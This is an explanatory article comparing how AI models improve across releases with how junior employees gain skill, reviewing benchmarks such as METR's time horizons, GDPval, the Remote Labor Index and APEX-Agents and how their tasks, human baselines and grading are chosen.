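# Measuring AI progress on workplace tasks against how people gain skill

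## Improvement across AI models and improvement in a person

Researchers who measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often test models on office work that a company might give a junior employee, such as filling in a spreadsheet, drafting a memo or fixing a fault in a program. Newer models tend to do this work better than older ones, and junior employees also improve, so people compare the two. But an employee who writes a better report in December than in January is the same person with eleven more months of experience. When AI test results rise over the same year, it is usually because a developer has released a new model.

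### Tasks, jobs and tests

A *task* is one bounded piece of work with a result that someone can check, such as preparing the sales report for March. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research organisation METR publishes its measurements, adds that the parts of the work must be connected. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complex system can be a single long task when each repair exposes the next fault.

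A *job* is a changing collection of tasks and the responsibility for noticing which ones need doing. The analyst who prepares the March report also answers questions about it and notices when a branch has stopped sending figures. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member at the research group Epoch AI tried AI agents on three tasks from his own work and forecast when they would succeed. He did not expect to lose his job when they did, because he would shift his effort to whatever AI still did badly. For instance, if a model wrote better podcast questions than the staff did, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

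A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, such as fifty spreadsheet assignments, each with its source files and a marking sheet. A *deliverable* is the finished product of a task. For the March report, the deliverable is the workbook and its commentary, not the message saying that the report is ready.

A model by itself takes in text or images and usually returns text. The *scaffold* is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. A model without a scaffold can describe how to build the March workbook, but it needs one to open the sales export, build the workbook, check the totals and save the file. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests an "agent" is testing the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic also reports that scaffold design substantially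 affects long coding projects. A tester who changes both the model and the scaffold between two tests therefore can't tell which of them raised the score.

A *human baseline* is the measured results of people who did the same tasks as the AI system under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving these people the same instructions, response format and tools as the system. For the March report, ten analysts could receive the same sales export and one-page brief as the model, and be allowed to phone the branch manager only if the model can too.

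### What makes work junior

The SFIA Foundation's skills framework for digital jobs has seven levels of responsibility. According to its *Levels of responsibility*, workers at the lowest level do routine tasks under close supervision, follow instructions and need guidance to finish. According to a companion guide, they can expect clear, specific instructions and regular reviews of their work, asking for help is normal, and they plan only their own tasks. Workers get less help at higher levels. In the foundation's side-by-side chart of the levels, supervision becomes routine at level 2, where workers use their own discretion on routine problems, and at level 3 they manage their own work under general direction.

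Junior work has a narrow scope. Someone else writes the instructions and checks the result before anyone relies on it, and everyone expects the worker to need less help as the months go by. A test can reproduce all of this in one sitting except the expectation of needing less help, which concerns change over time.

Being junior is also different from being new to a project. METR suggests reading its two-hour tasks as work that a *low-context worker*, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, could finish in two hours. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They know their trade but are new to the code they are given. By contrast, a junior analyst who has prepared eleven monthly reports has modest general skill but knows this particular report well.

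### What a model keeps after release

Most of what a model can do depends on its *weights*, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The weights normally don't change once the model is in service. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes training and deployment as separate phases, with updates in discrete steps. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't change its weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises customers that a model ID always refers to the same weights and that an updated version gets a new ID. The promise doesn't cover the software that delivers the model to users, and changes to that software occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly.

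A model with fixed weights can still adapt within a session, because its output depends on its *context*, meaning the instructions, files and conversation it has been given. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a model. Its first few paragraphs were poor, but after he rewrote them and showed it the result, its suggestions improved. The model lost what it had learned about his preferences when the session ended.

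Information has to be saved in stored memory to last until the next session. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) finds that production assistants overwhelmingly use this method and don't update the model's weights. For example, each session of Claude Code, a programming tool, starts with a fresh context, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The software then loads the user's written instructions and only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes the model wrote in earlier sessions. Anthropic advises users to write down, among other things, whatever a new teammate would need to know.

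Patel doubts that such notes could hold much of what an employee learns. He compares the arrangement to a saxophone lesson in which a student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. The forum post *When Memories Get Good* argues that the notes are hard to write because a model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy of itself would lack, and put that into very few words. The saxophone is an extreme case, however. Much of what an analyst learns about a monthly report can be put into sentences, such as "count returns in the month of the original sale", so notes should be more useful in an office than in a music lesson. Judgement about which figures will worry the head of sales is harder to write down.

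Some developers do retrain models on what happens in use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is the clearest example. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) calls the firm's frequent updates unusual and says that most other providers release a new named model every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes training a coding model on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Each version has different weights, so by the definitions used here this is a rapid series of releases, even though the model learns from real work. It also learns from many users' work, whereas an employee learns from their own. Google researchers have published a method for moving what a model learns in use into its weights during an offline phase, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index,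 And Nobody Will Announce It* treats it as research that may not ship.

### Three measures of improvement

With that background, the three terms are easy to keep apart.

- A *release trend* is the change in test results from one AI model to the next, plotted by release date. An office would get one by giving the same fifty spreadsheet assignments to every new model. METR's chart of time horizons (the length of task that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate) is a published example.
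- A *practice gain* is the improvement that one person, or one model with fixed weights, makes through experience of a task. If an analyst's reports needed nine corrections at first and need two now, and the reports are equally hard, the difference is a practice gain.
- A *tenure curve* is average performance in a job plotted against time spent in it. A firm could draw one by averaging the report scores of all its analysts in their first month, their second month and so on.

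A tenure curve follows only the people who stay, so it can overstate the gain from practice that people often take it to show. For example, if five analysts' first reports score 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, the average is 12. If all five stay for a year and each improves by 3 points, the average rises to 15. If the two weakest leave and the other three improve by the same amount, those three score 15, 17 and 19, and the average rises by 5 points to 17, although each of them improved by only 3.

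### The monthly report

Suppose that a wholesale company needs a sales report every month. Someone turns an export from the accounting system into a workbook and a two-page commentary, and a supervisor marks the draft against the same twenty-point checklist before it goes out. The brief is short and omits several local habits, such as how to treat returns and which old branch codes still turn up in the data. A new analyst and an AI model, Model A, both start in January. In December the developer releases Model B, and the company has it prepare the December report and, for comparison, the January one as well. The scaffold stays the same throughout. These scores are invented:

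| Who prepares the report | January score | December score |
|---|---|---|
| New analyst | 11 | 18 |
| Model A, starting without notes each month | 13 | 13 |
| Model A, keeping notes from month to month | 13 | 16 |
| Model B, starting without notes | 15 | 15 |
| Model B, reading Model A's notes | – | 18 |

The analyst's twelfth report scores 7 points more than her first. The gain comes from practice if the December report was no easier than the January one. The company can't test the analyst without her experience, but it could ask another newcomer to prepare the December report. If the newcomer scores 11, as the analyst did in January, experience is the likely explanation for the 7 points.

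The check is simpler for Model A because the company can run the model on the same month's data with and without its notes. Without notes, it scores 13 in both months. With notes, it scores 16 in December, so its practice gain is 3 points. All of that gain is stored in the notes file, so the score drops back to 13 if someone deletes it. The experiments in *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) show the same broad pattern. Results rose for models that stored lessons from feedback and stayed flat for the same models without those lessons.

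Model B's first report scores 15 against 13 for Model A's. Neither model had notes, so the 2 points are one step in a release trend. Nobody at the company taught Model B anything. The developer trained a different system, and every other customer gets the same improvement on the same day. (One step is thin evidence of a trend, and a difference of 2 points could be luck. METR runs each task six times for this reason. The analyst, of course, can only write her first report once.)

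The last row combines the two. When Model B reads Model A's notes, it scores 18, which is 5 points above Model A's first report. In this example, 2 of those points come from the new model and 3 from the notes, though in practice the two effects may not simply add up. Model B has had no practice of its own and is like a new employee who inherits a good handover file. Tablan and colleagues also tested this kind of handover, and each of their two models did better with the other's stored lessons than with none.

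Unless a new model comes out or someone adds to the notes, there is no reason to expect the AI's score to rise further next year. A manager who sees only the company's scores could miss this. "The AI" scored 13 in January and 18 in December, after the switch to Model B with the old notes, while the analyst went from 11 to 18. The two lines would look similar on a chart, and the manager might conclude that the AI learns the job nearly as fast as a person does.

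### What people want from the comparison

Employers can use it to choose between an agent and a person. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who likens an agent to an employee or intern one would hire and asks when anyone would prefer the agent for the work. The answer depends partly on how long the work will last. Model A beats the new analyst in the January column, which is the relevant one for a single report. For a post lasting a year or more, the employer also needs the gains from practice, and a tenure curve helps show what a typical analyst who stays that long can do.

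Patel says he still hires a person to tidy up transcripts because, although a model can technically do it, he can't get it to improve over time and learn his preferences. In a reply below the essay, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that learning may well be the limit for podcasting tasks but doubts that it is for most useful work. He argued in mid-2025 that models lost to people who had only three hours for a software engineering task, usually because the models were confused or bad at acting as agents. Where he is right, the next model's better first reports matter more than any amount of note-keeping.

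Training raises the narrower question of whether an hour spent on corrections today will save time next month. The answer depends on whether there is a practice gain, and a better second draft doesn't establish one. The staff member at Epoch AI gave a model about forty comments over two rounds on a draft article. Some faults disappeared but new ones appeared, and he concluded that he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch. Even a successful revision would have shown only that the model could use comments on that article. To test for a practice gain, he would have had to give the model another article to write and count how many of the old mistakes recurred.

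Forecasters mostly rely on trends across model releases because they want to predict what later systems will do. Epoch AI recommends choosing real tasks from people's jobs and retrying them regularly as AI improves. In February 2026, it gave AI an even chance of writing a satisfactory newsletter article, with two rounds of comments, by about late 2028 or early 2029. That forecast does not address whether the same model would write better articles after a year on the job. Patel separated the two kinds of improvement when he gave dates on which he would take an even bet. He chose 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, and 2032 for an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his channel and preferences as deeply as a human editor would.

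## Choosing the tasks and the people to compare with

When comparing an AI model with junior employees, the choice of tasks or of the people who attempt them can determine the result before the model is tested. A model that fails at half of a senior auditor's work may manage most of what a trainee auditor does, and a good engineer can look slow because the code is unfamiliar.

### Starting from a list of occupations

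Many testers start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It breaks each occupation into short task statements, such as "Prepare staff work schedules and assign specific duties" for general managers. It also includes survey ratings of how relevant, important and frequent each task is. A tester who samples from these statements can report how much of an occupation the test covers, and has less freedom to pick tasks that suit a model.

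A task statement comes with no files, brief or standard of quality, so someone has to invent them to turn it into an assignment. O\*NET also has a single list for each occupation, which doesn't show which tasks the newest member of staff does. And the ratings don't show how many hours a task takes. A task that takes five minutes every day is more frequent than one that fills the last three days of every month, although the monthly task takes more than ten times as many hours.

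### Asking experts to write the tasks

OpenAI recruited professionals to write assignments for GDPval, its benchmark of office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). To choose the occupations first, the company took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and looked within each for the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. It had GPT-4o label every O\*NET task in an occupation as digital or not. Each task's weight was the average of its three ratings, and an occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks carried at least 60% of the weight. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

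The experts needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. Fewer than one in ten applicants were accepted, and those who were had 14 years' experience on average. They wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on the kind of work they had done themselves. Every task went through at least three human reviews. In one of these, someone from the same occupation checked that a colleague could complete the task with the material supplied. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and the published comparisons between models and experts use this set.

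A task package consists of a request and a deliverable. The request is a written brief, and about two thirds of the tasks add reference files, such as spreadsheets, slide decks, design drawings or recordings. The deliverable is the expert's finished product. The model is given only the request and its files, and graders then compare its output with the expert's.

The median task takes 4 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 7 hours in their main text and 8.6 hours for the full set in an appendix, but the median is a better guide because a few very long tasks (the longest is 605 hours) raise the average. The experts reported these times themselves, and reviewers from the same occupation checked and sometimes corrected them.

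This method gives GDPval realistic files and tasks that people who know the job have confirmed are worth doing. But GDPval is not a sample of junior work, and it isn't presented as one. A finance expert with more than 20 years' experience praised the tasks as "situations that only someone with years of experience in the field would fully comprehend". A retail executive recognised their regular work in the tasks, including revenue forecasts and presentations for senior management. The automated screening also flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as those that would take five minutes, although five-minute jobs can take up a good part of a junior employee's day.

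The set must still contain some junior tasks, since a quarter of the assignments take two hours or less. They are hard to identify because reviewers rated each task for difficulty, representativeness, time and quality, but not for the grade of employee who would normally do it. The tasks also don't represent anyone's full working week. The 220 released tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks in their occupations, about 14%, and each assignment counts equally in the score regardless of how many hours people spend on that kind of work.

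GDPval resembles junior work in its instructions. Graders judged 89% of the requests to be about as clear and detailed as they would be in real life, and clear instructions are part of how the SFIA Foundation's framework defines work at the lowest level. The instructions also make the tasks easier. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts in an earlier version of the released set to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

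### Collecting work that clients have bought

Freelance marketplaces supply tasks that nobody wrote as a test. SWE-Lancer contains about 1,400 software jobs from the marketplace Upwork, for which clients paid more than $1 million in total. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects from a wider range of trades. Each job has a price that a client was willing to pay, so the tasks are clearly realistic.

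However, clients advertise only certain kinds of work to freelancers. A company can hire a stranger to fix a fault or draw a floor plan, but it is less likely to hire one for work that depends on knowing the company's history, such as reconciling this month's accounts with last month's. A client who writes a job advertisement has also already done part of the work by deciding what needs doing and explaining the background. Freelance tasks are therefore better for comparing AI with outside contractors than with staff. They can also cover a narrow range of occupations. SWE-Lancer covers only two of O\*NET's 23 occupational families.

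### Having a model write the exams

Experts are expensive, and the tasks they write go out of date as models improve. In *Self-building benchmarks*, a working paper for the US research organisation Brookings Institution, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) tried to do without experts. They took 2,058 core O\*NET tasks from business and finance, computing and management. For each one, they asked the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet what materials and tools an exam would need, and whether a candidate could sit it remotely. They kept the 149 tasks (7%) that needed only text and data, and no tools.

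A model then wrote each exam in six steps, producing materials including the candidate's instructions, synthetic data, an answer key and a marking program. An exam was valid only if its answer key scored at least 99% and it passed checks for faults such as references to invented websites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote valid exams for 83% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and o3 for 16%. One rejected exam was meant to test whether a programmer could correct errors, but asked candidates to report whether their own program had passed.

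Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5% on the valid exams and models released in 2025 averaged 66.5%. That looks like a huge improvement in a year, but much of it has little to do with occupational skill. The marking program gave no points to answers in the wrong format, and GPT-4o submitted invalid answers 49% of the time. Often it explained how someone might complete the exam instead of completing it. Across the four 2024 models, the average rate of invalid answers was about 34%, against 5% for the eight from 2025. Dividing each group's average score by its share of valid answers gives roughly 62% for 2024 and 70% for 2025. By this rough calculation, about two thirds of the 26-point gain came from newer models handing in something that the program could mark. (The older models may have failed to answer the harder exams in particular, in which case the calculation understates the gain in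 skill.)

The zeros are fair, because an employee who answered an assignment with advice on how to do it would also deserve no marks. But these scores are a poor measure of how much the models know about budgets, and a better prompt or scaffold might have removed many of the zeros.

A more basic problem is that no people took the exams. Nobody knows whether a competent junior employee would get 50% or 95%, so a score of 66% can't be compared with theirs. The authors acknowledge this and suggest hiring freelancers to take the same exams. Some exams also probably don't test the duty they are named after. Models averaged 93% on keeping up to date with equal-opportunity law, but a human resources specialist does this over years, and a written exam can test only a moment of it. Models averaged 13% on calculating an online shop's revenue and expenses with accounting or spreadsheet software, but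 they had no spreadsheet, and a junior employee without a spreadsheet or calculator might also do poorly.

The exams are still attractive because they are inexpensive. If people did sit them, a tester could produce new ones for each model release and repeat the human testing on a sample.

### Which work gets tested

These methods all leave gaps in similar places. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) maps 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, onto O\*NET's occupations and work activities. A model did the mapping, using samples from the larger benchmarks, and human annotators agreed with it about 90% of the time on 90 examples.

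Wang and colleagues found that the benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital by their measure but makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but makes up 0.3%. They attribute this to convenience, because a benchmark is easier to build when the instructions are simple to write and a program can check the answer. This favours programming and probably also the tidier tasks within every other occupation.

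With only 220 tasks, GDPval covers 11 of the 23 job families (47.8%), and no other benchmark in this comparison covers more. But a family counts as covered if even one task falls in it, so high coverage doesn't mean that a benchmark tests any one job thoroughly. Someone interested in junior accountants would learn more from forty accounting tasks than from one task in each of forty occupations.

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks by their economic value alone. They began with a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like to hand each duty in their occupation to AI. They ranked the occupations that averaged above 3 by total wages and kept 35, then built 130 tasks around the duties workers most wanted to hand over. For reporters, one such duty is checking facts against reference material. In the JobBench task, the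 agent receives several years of water-quality data and official guidance, and has to find where pollution exceeded the limits before preparing a package for the editors. The GDPval reporter task the researchers compare it with starts later, when someone has already assembled the sources and the article needs editing.

The best of 36 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9% on the harder half of JobBench's tasks. Workers chose the duties, so the score is evidence of how well AI does work they would gladly give up. They might well give the same work to a trainee if they had one, though the survey didn't cover this. If so, JobBench may be closer to junior work than its builders intended.

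JobBench also filters its tasks. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if the agents' pooled attempts satisfied more than 90% of the marking scheme. This removes tasks with faulty marking schemes, but also any task that no agent at the time could do. A benchmark built this way can't show how much of an occupation's work agents are still unable to do.

### Whom METR times

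In GDPval, the expert who wrote the task also attempts it, and that person knows the material and has done such work for years. METR hires outsiders and measures how long they take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) call these people baseliners in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They are the professionals mentioned earlier, with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have only the task's instructions and files to work from.

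On most of the longer tasks, baseliners work on the same computer platform as the AI agents. METR records their screens and voices to catch cheating, and pays bonuses for finishing and for being faster than other baseliners. The original study used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 of the 169 tasks, the researchers had no suitable human times, so they estimated them.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For three attempts, this is the cube root of the three times multiplied together. Times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 70. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted the success of AI models better.

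These times include some effort that has little to do with the task itself. The researchers watched 50 recordings and saw that, on the shortest tasks (5 to 15 minutes), people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An employee who does the same task every week doesn't have this delay.

### What it is worth to know the project

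People in real jobs rely on earlier conversations, familiarity with the files and knowledge of what the organisation cares about. The baseliners have none of this, so METR likens them to new hires and warns that its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need for equivalent work in their own job.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the difference. They took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, split one into two jobs, and recorded how long the repository's maintainers needed for each job. Outside contractors then attempted some of the same jobs, and maintainers scored the results. A score of 1 means that the code was ready to use, 0.75 that it had only trivial faults, and 0.25 that it needed small corrections first. Times for both maintainers and contractors are available for four of the jobs.

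| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 |
| Correct a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Half of a two-part issue (contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainer. The column of extra time shows that every contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more, whether the job took the maintainer five minutes or twenty. That looks more like time spent getting to know the repository than a difference in working speed. If so, contractors would take much less than 18 times as long on a job that takes a maintainer two days.

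Four jobs is a very small sample, but the researchers found something similar in another set of programming tasks. Annotators had estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting used to the code. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two estimated at between one and four hours took between two and three hours, as expected. The 8-minute task shows that getting used to the code doesn't always take long.

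An employee faces this delay once or a few times and then works at closer to the maintainer's speed. A model that keeps no notes starts every job as an outsider. In METR's experiment, three models from 2024 succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. None of them produced an acceptable version of the comments in ten files, which a maintainer finished in under five minutes. However, the models struggled for different reasons from the contractors. Contractors often had to look up the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the size and connections of a real code base.

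METR compares its baseliners to new hires, and they do lack context as new hires do. But Kwa and colleagues think the baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. Their lack of context makes them slower, while their skill makes them faster. A model that matches them on a two-hour task has therefore matched a strong professional in the first week at a new company. Graduates in their first job lack both the context and the skill, so most would presumably need longer than two hours, or fail.

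### What happens to the failed attempts

On METR's two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. METR excludes the failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, because some people lacked the right expertise and some gave up for no obvious reason. The pay scheme also encouraged giving up, since a contractor who was stuck could earn more by moving to another task.

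Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, because slow people are more likely to run out of time or patience. Suppose ten people attempt a task. Four finish, in 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours, and six give up. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.3 hours. If the other six would each have needed 8 hours, the geometric mean for all ten would be 5.6 hours. A model that completes this task is credited with 3.3 hours' work. Kwa and colleagues accept that they may be underestimating the models for this reason, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeed.

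The method also favours people because a model's time horizon counts its failures, while the human times come only from people who succeeded. When the researchers calculated a time horizon for the baseliners in the same way as for a model, they got about 1.5 hours, although they had paid these people to spend up to 8 hours on a task. They think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low. Even so, the result suggests that not every professional can do every "two-hour task" in two hours.

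A study of how people improve has to count the failures, reporting the success rate together with the time. Suppose the ten people from the example are in their first month, and a second group of ten with a year's experience attempts the same task. In the second group, four people finish in 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours, as in the first group, four more finish in 6 hours each, and only two give up. Twice as many people succeed, yet the geometric mean of the successful times rises from 3.3 to 4.5 hours, so a chart of those times would show employees getting slower with experience.

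### A specification for junior budget analysts

A test of junior work could use parts of all these methods. The design below is for junior budget analysts in city governments, and its hours are invented. To get real hours, the tester would ask several dozen first-year analysts to keep a diary for a few weeks spread over the budget cycle, and would use O\*NET's list to check that nothing important was missing.

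| Task | Hours a week | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Check departments' budget estimates for completeness, accuracy and compliance with the rules | 14 | 41% |
| Update the monthly report on spending against budget | 10 | 29% |
| Answer written questions from departments | 6 | 18% |
| Prepare figures for cost-benefit comparisons | 4 | 12% |
| Attend meetings and telephone people about missing figures | 6 | not tested |

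The weights are shares of the 34 hours that the test covers, and the tester would state next to every score that 6 of the 40 hours are missing. Weighting by hours can change the result noticeably. If a model succeeds at 30% of the budget checks, 80% of the monthly reports, 90% of the questions and 60% of the cost-benefit work, its plain average is 65%, but its weighted average is 59% because it does worst on the task that takes analysts the most time. The low score on budget checks is realistic. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler report that checking budget estimates was among the hardest of the generated exams, where models averaged 19%.

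For each of the four tasks, the tester collects ten assignments that junior analysts received in the past year, including short ones, and removes confidential details. The files come from a city where none of the participants has worked, so they and the AI model are all low-context workers.

Three groups of 30 people take part. The first group is in its first month as budget analysts, the second has about a year's experience, and the third has at least five years' experience. Each person does two assignments of each kind, eight in all, so each group attempts every assignment six times. The model also attempts each assignment six times, as in METR's tests. If an assignment takes an hour and a half on average, the human attempts take about 1,080 hours in total, less than half of what METR needed for its original study.

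The conditions are the same for the people and the model:

- They get the same brief, files, software and time limit.
- They can send written questions to one contact, who answers from a prepared sheet.
- They receive no feedback until they have finished, and the model carries no notes from one assignment to the next.
- Markers use one checklist and don't know whose work they are reading.

People may not use AI assistants, because that would compare a model with a person using a model. They earn an hourly wage with a bonus for quality, so that no one gains by giving up early. The tester counts an unfinished assignment as a failure and keeps a record of the time spent on it.

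The three group averages would be three points on a tenure curve for the occupation. The difference between the first two wouldn't come only from practice, because the groups contain different people and some of each year's recruits will have left. It would also leave out what the analysts have learned about their own city, since that knowledge doesn't help with unfamiliar files. To include it, the tester could repeat the exercise inside one large budget office with the office's own files, and give the model the same written guidance that new staff receive. If the one-year analysts were only slightly better than the newcomers on the unfamiliar city's files but far better on their own office's files, most of what they had learned in the year would be specific to that office.

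## Deciding what counts as work done well enough

After people and AI models have done the same assignments, someone has to decide which results are good enough. A judge can pick the better of two deliverables without knowing who made them, or decide whether a reasonable client would accept one. An AI model can mark the work against a checklist, a program can test it automatically, or an expert can review the whole product as a workplace would receive it. The same deliverable can pass under one method and fail under another.

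### Picking the better of two deliverables

In GDPval, experts from the occupation compare a professional's deliverable with the model's and pick the better one or call a tie. The usual score is the *win-or-tie rate*, the share of comparisons in which the experts rate the model's deliverable at least as good as the professional's.

Counting ties can change how far apart two models appear. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review of three benchmarks for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) give figures for two versions of GPT-5.2. The Pro version won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while the ordinary version won 50% and tied 21%. The gap is 10 points on wins alone and 3 points with ties included. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work.

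A comparison shows only which of two deliverables is better. If two budgets contain the same serious error, a judge may call them tied even though neither is usable. Judges may also prefer the one with the nicer layout, and Brand and Burnham say they don't know what GDPval does to prevent this. A tester could check by changing one important figure in a professional's deliverable and counting how often judges fail to prefer the original. The tester could also ask judges whether they would use either deliverable, to identify ties between two bad ones.

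### Acceptance by a reasonable client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a client who had commissioned a project would accept the AI's version. The benchmark has 240 freelance projects, including product animations, architectural drawings, games and data analysis.

The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork and dropped those that need physical labour, a team, contact with the client or a long wait before anyone can judge the result, which left 43. They advertised in each category and recruited 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for $41 each on average. The researchers also took some projects from outside Upwork, with the makers' permission, and commissioned a few. After several rounds of checking, they had 240 projects in 23 categories. They keep 230 of these private so that developers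 can't train models on them.

Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished deliverable. The professionals reported their hours and the price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a judge reads the brief and then examines the professional's deliverable and the AI's, knowing which is which. The AI's work gets a 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, a 2 if it is acceptable and as good as the professional's, and a 3 if it is better. Where the professional's work has small flaws, the judge has to tolerate similar flaws in the AI's. Three judges mark each deliverable and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. The best agent in the first test, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects. By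 July 2026, the top score on the RLI page was 15.8%.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate checklist for each project but gave this up because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The better evidence comes from the researchers, who re-examined every pass. Two of them also re-marked a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no wrong rejections. However, a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrong-rejection rate as high as 5.8%, which is more than twice Manus's score.

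A judge spends an average of 11 minutes on each project. That is enough time to notice that a video lasts 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, but perhaps not that a floor plan has a doorway in the wrong place. Mazeika and colleagues expect judging to take longer, and judges to agree less, as the AI's work improves. A tester could give some of the accepted deliverables to people who have to use them, such as an animator who builds on a 3D model, and record what they send back.

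### The tools behind the early scores

Some of the early failures on the Remote Labor Index may have come from the scaffolds. Agents had one hour in total, and Brand and Burnham point out that their computers had little of the relevant software. One scaffold gave the agent a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so it had to use less capable alternatives. Another strongly encouraged agents to make videos with Google's Veo 3, so Veo's trouble with written text lowered the model's score. The $30 spending limit was probably not a problem, since the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate.

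Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 with two scaffolds. It completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a desktop. The difference is only about two projects, but it is as large as many of the differences between models in the same test.

The researchers later installed more software and extended the time limit considerably. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the one-hour limit can't explain most of the failures. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for newer models with even stronger scaffolds, so those scores reflect improvements in both the models and the scaffolds.

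### A checklist marked by an AI model

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers in *APEX-Agents*. They first had teams of professionals work on invented client projects for 5 to 10 days. The professionals took roles such as partner or associate, sent emails, did research and wrote reports, while one of them played the customer. The files from each project, 166 on average, make up a "world". There are 33 worlds and 480 tasks, 160 for each profession. Experienced professionals estimated that a task would take them a little under two hours on average.

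An agent has to find the few files it needs among many irrelevant ones. Brand and Burnham describe a task in which it must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, but the folders also contain files about another client and privacy laws from outside Europe. A junior employee's shared drive is more like this than like a GDPval task, which supplies only the necessary files. But 422 of the 480 tasks ask for a message, not a file, so the benchmark mostly tests whether an agent can find and work out the right answer, and much less whether it can produce a finished document. The experts also tested draft tasks on leading models and made the tasks harder, which may have left them unlike ordinary work.

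Each task has between one and ten criteria, about four on average, and an output passes only if it meets all of them. The judge is another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, which is given the output but not the steps that led to it. As a check, experts independently marked 747 criteria. The judge had wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that the outputs met and wrongly passed 1.3% of those they did not meet. If these errors are independent, the judge will fail about 7% of fully correct outputs on a task with four criteria, because one wrongly failed criterion fails the whole output.

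Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models in the test, and it came first. The experts found one wrong pass among the 84 criteria they used to check for favouritism, a rate similar to other models', but 84 is a small number. Each agent attempted every task eight times, and Vidgen and colleagues scored the same attempts in four ways. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| What the score measures | Score |
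|---|---|
| A single attempt meets every criterion | 24.0% |
| At least one of eight attempts meets every criterion | 36.7% |
| All eight attempts meet every criterion | 13.4% |
| Average share of criteria met | 39.5% |

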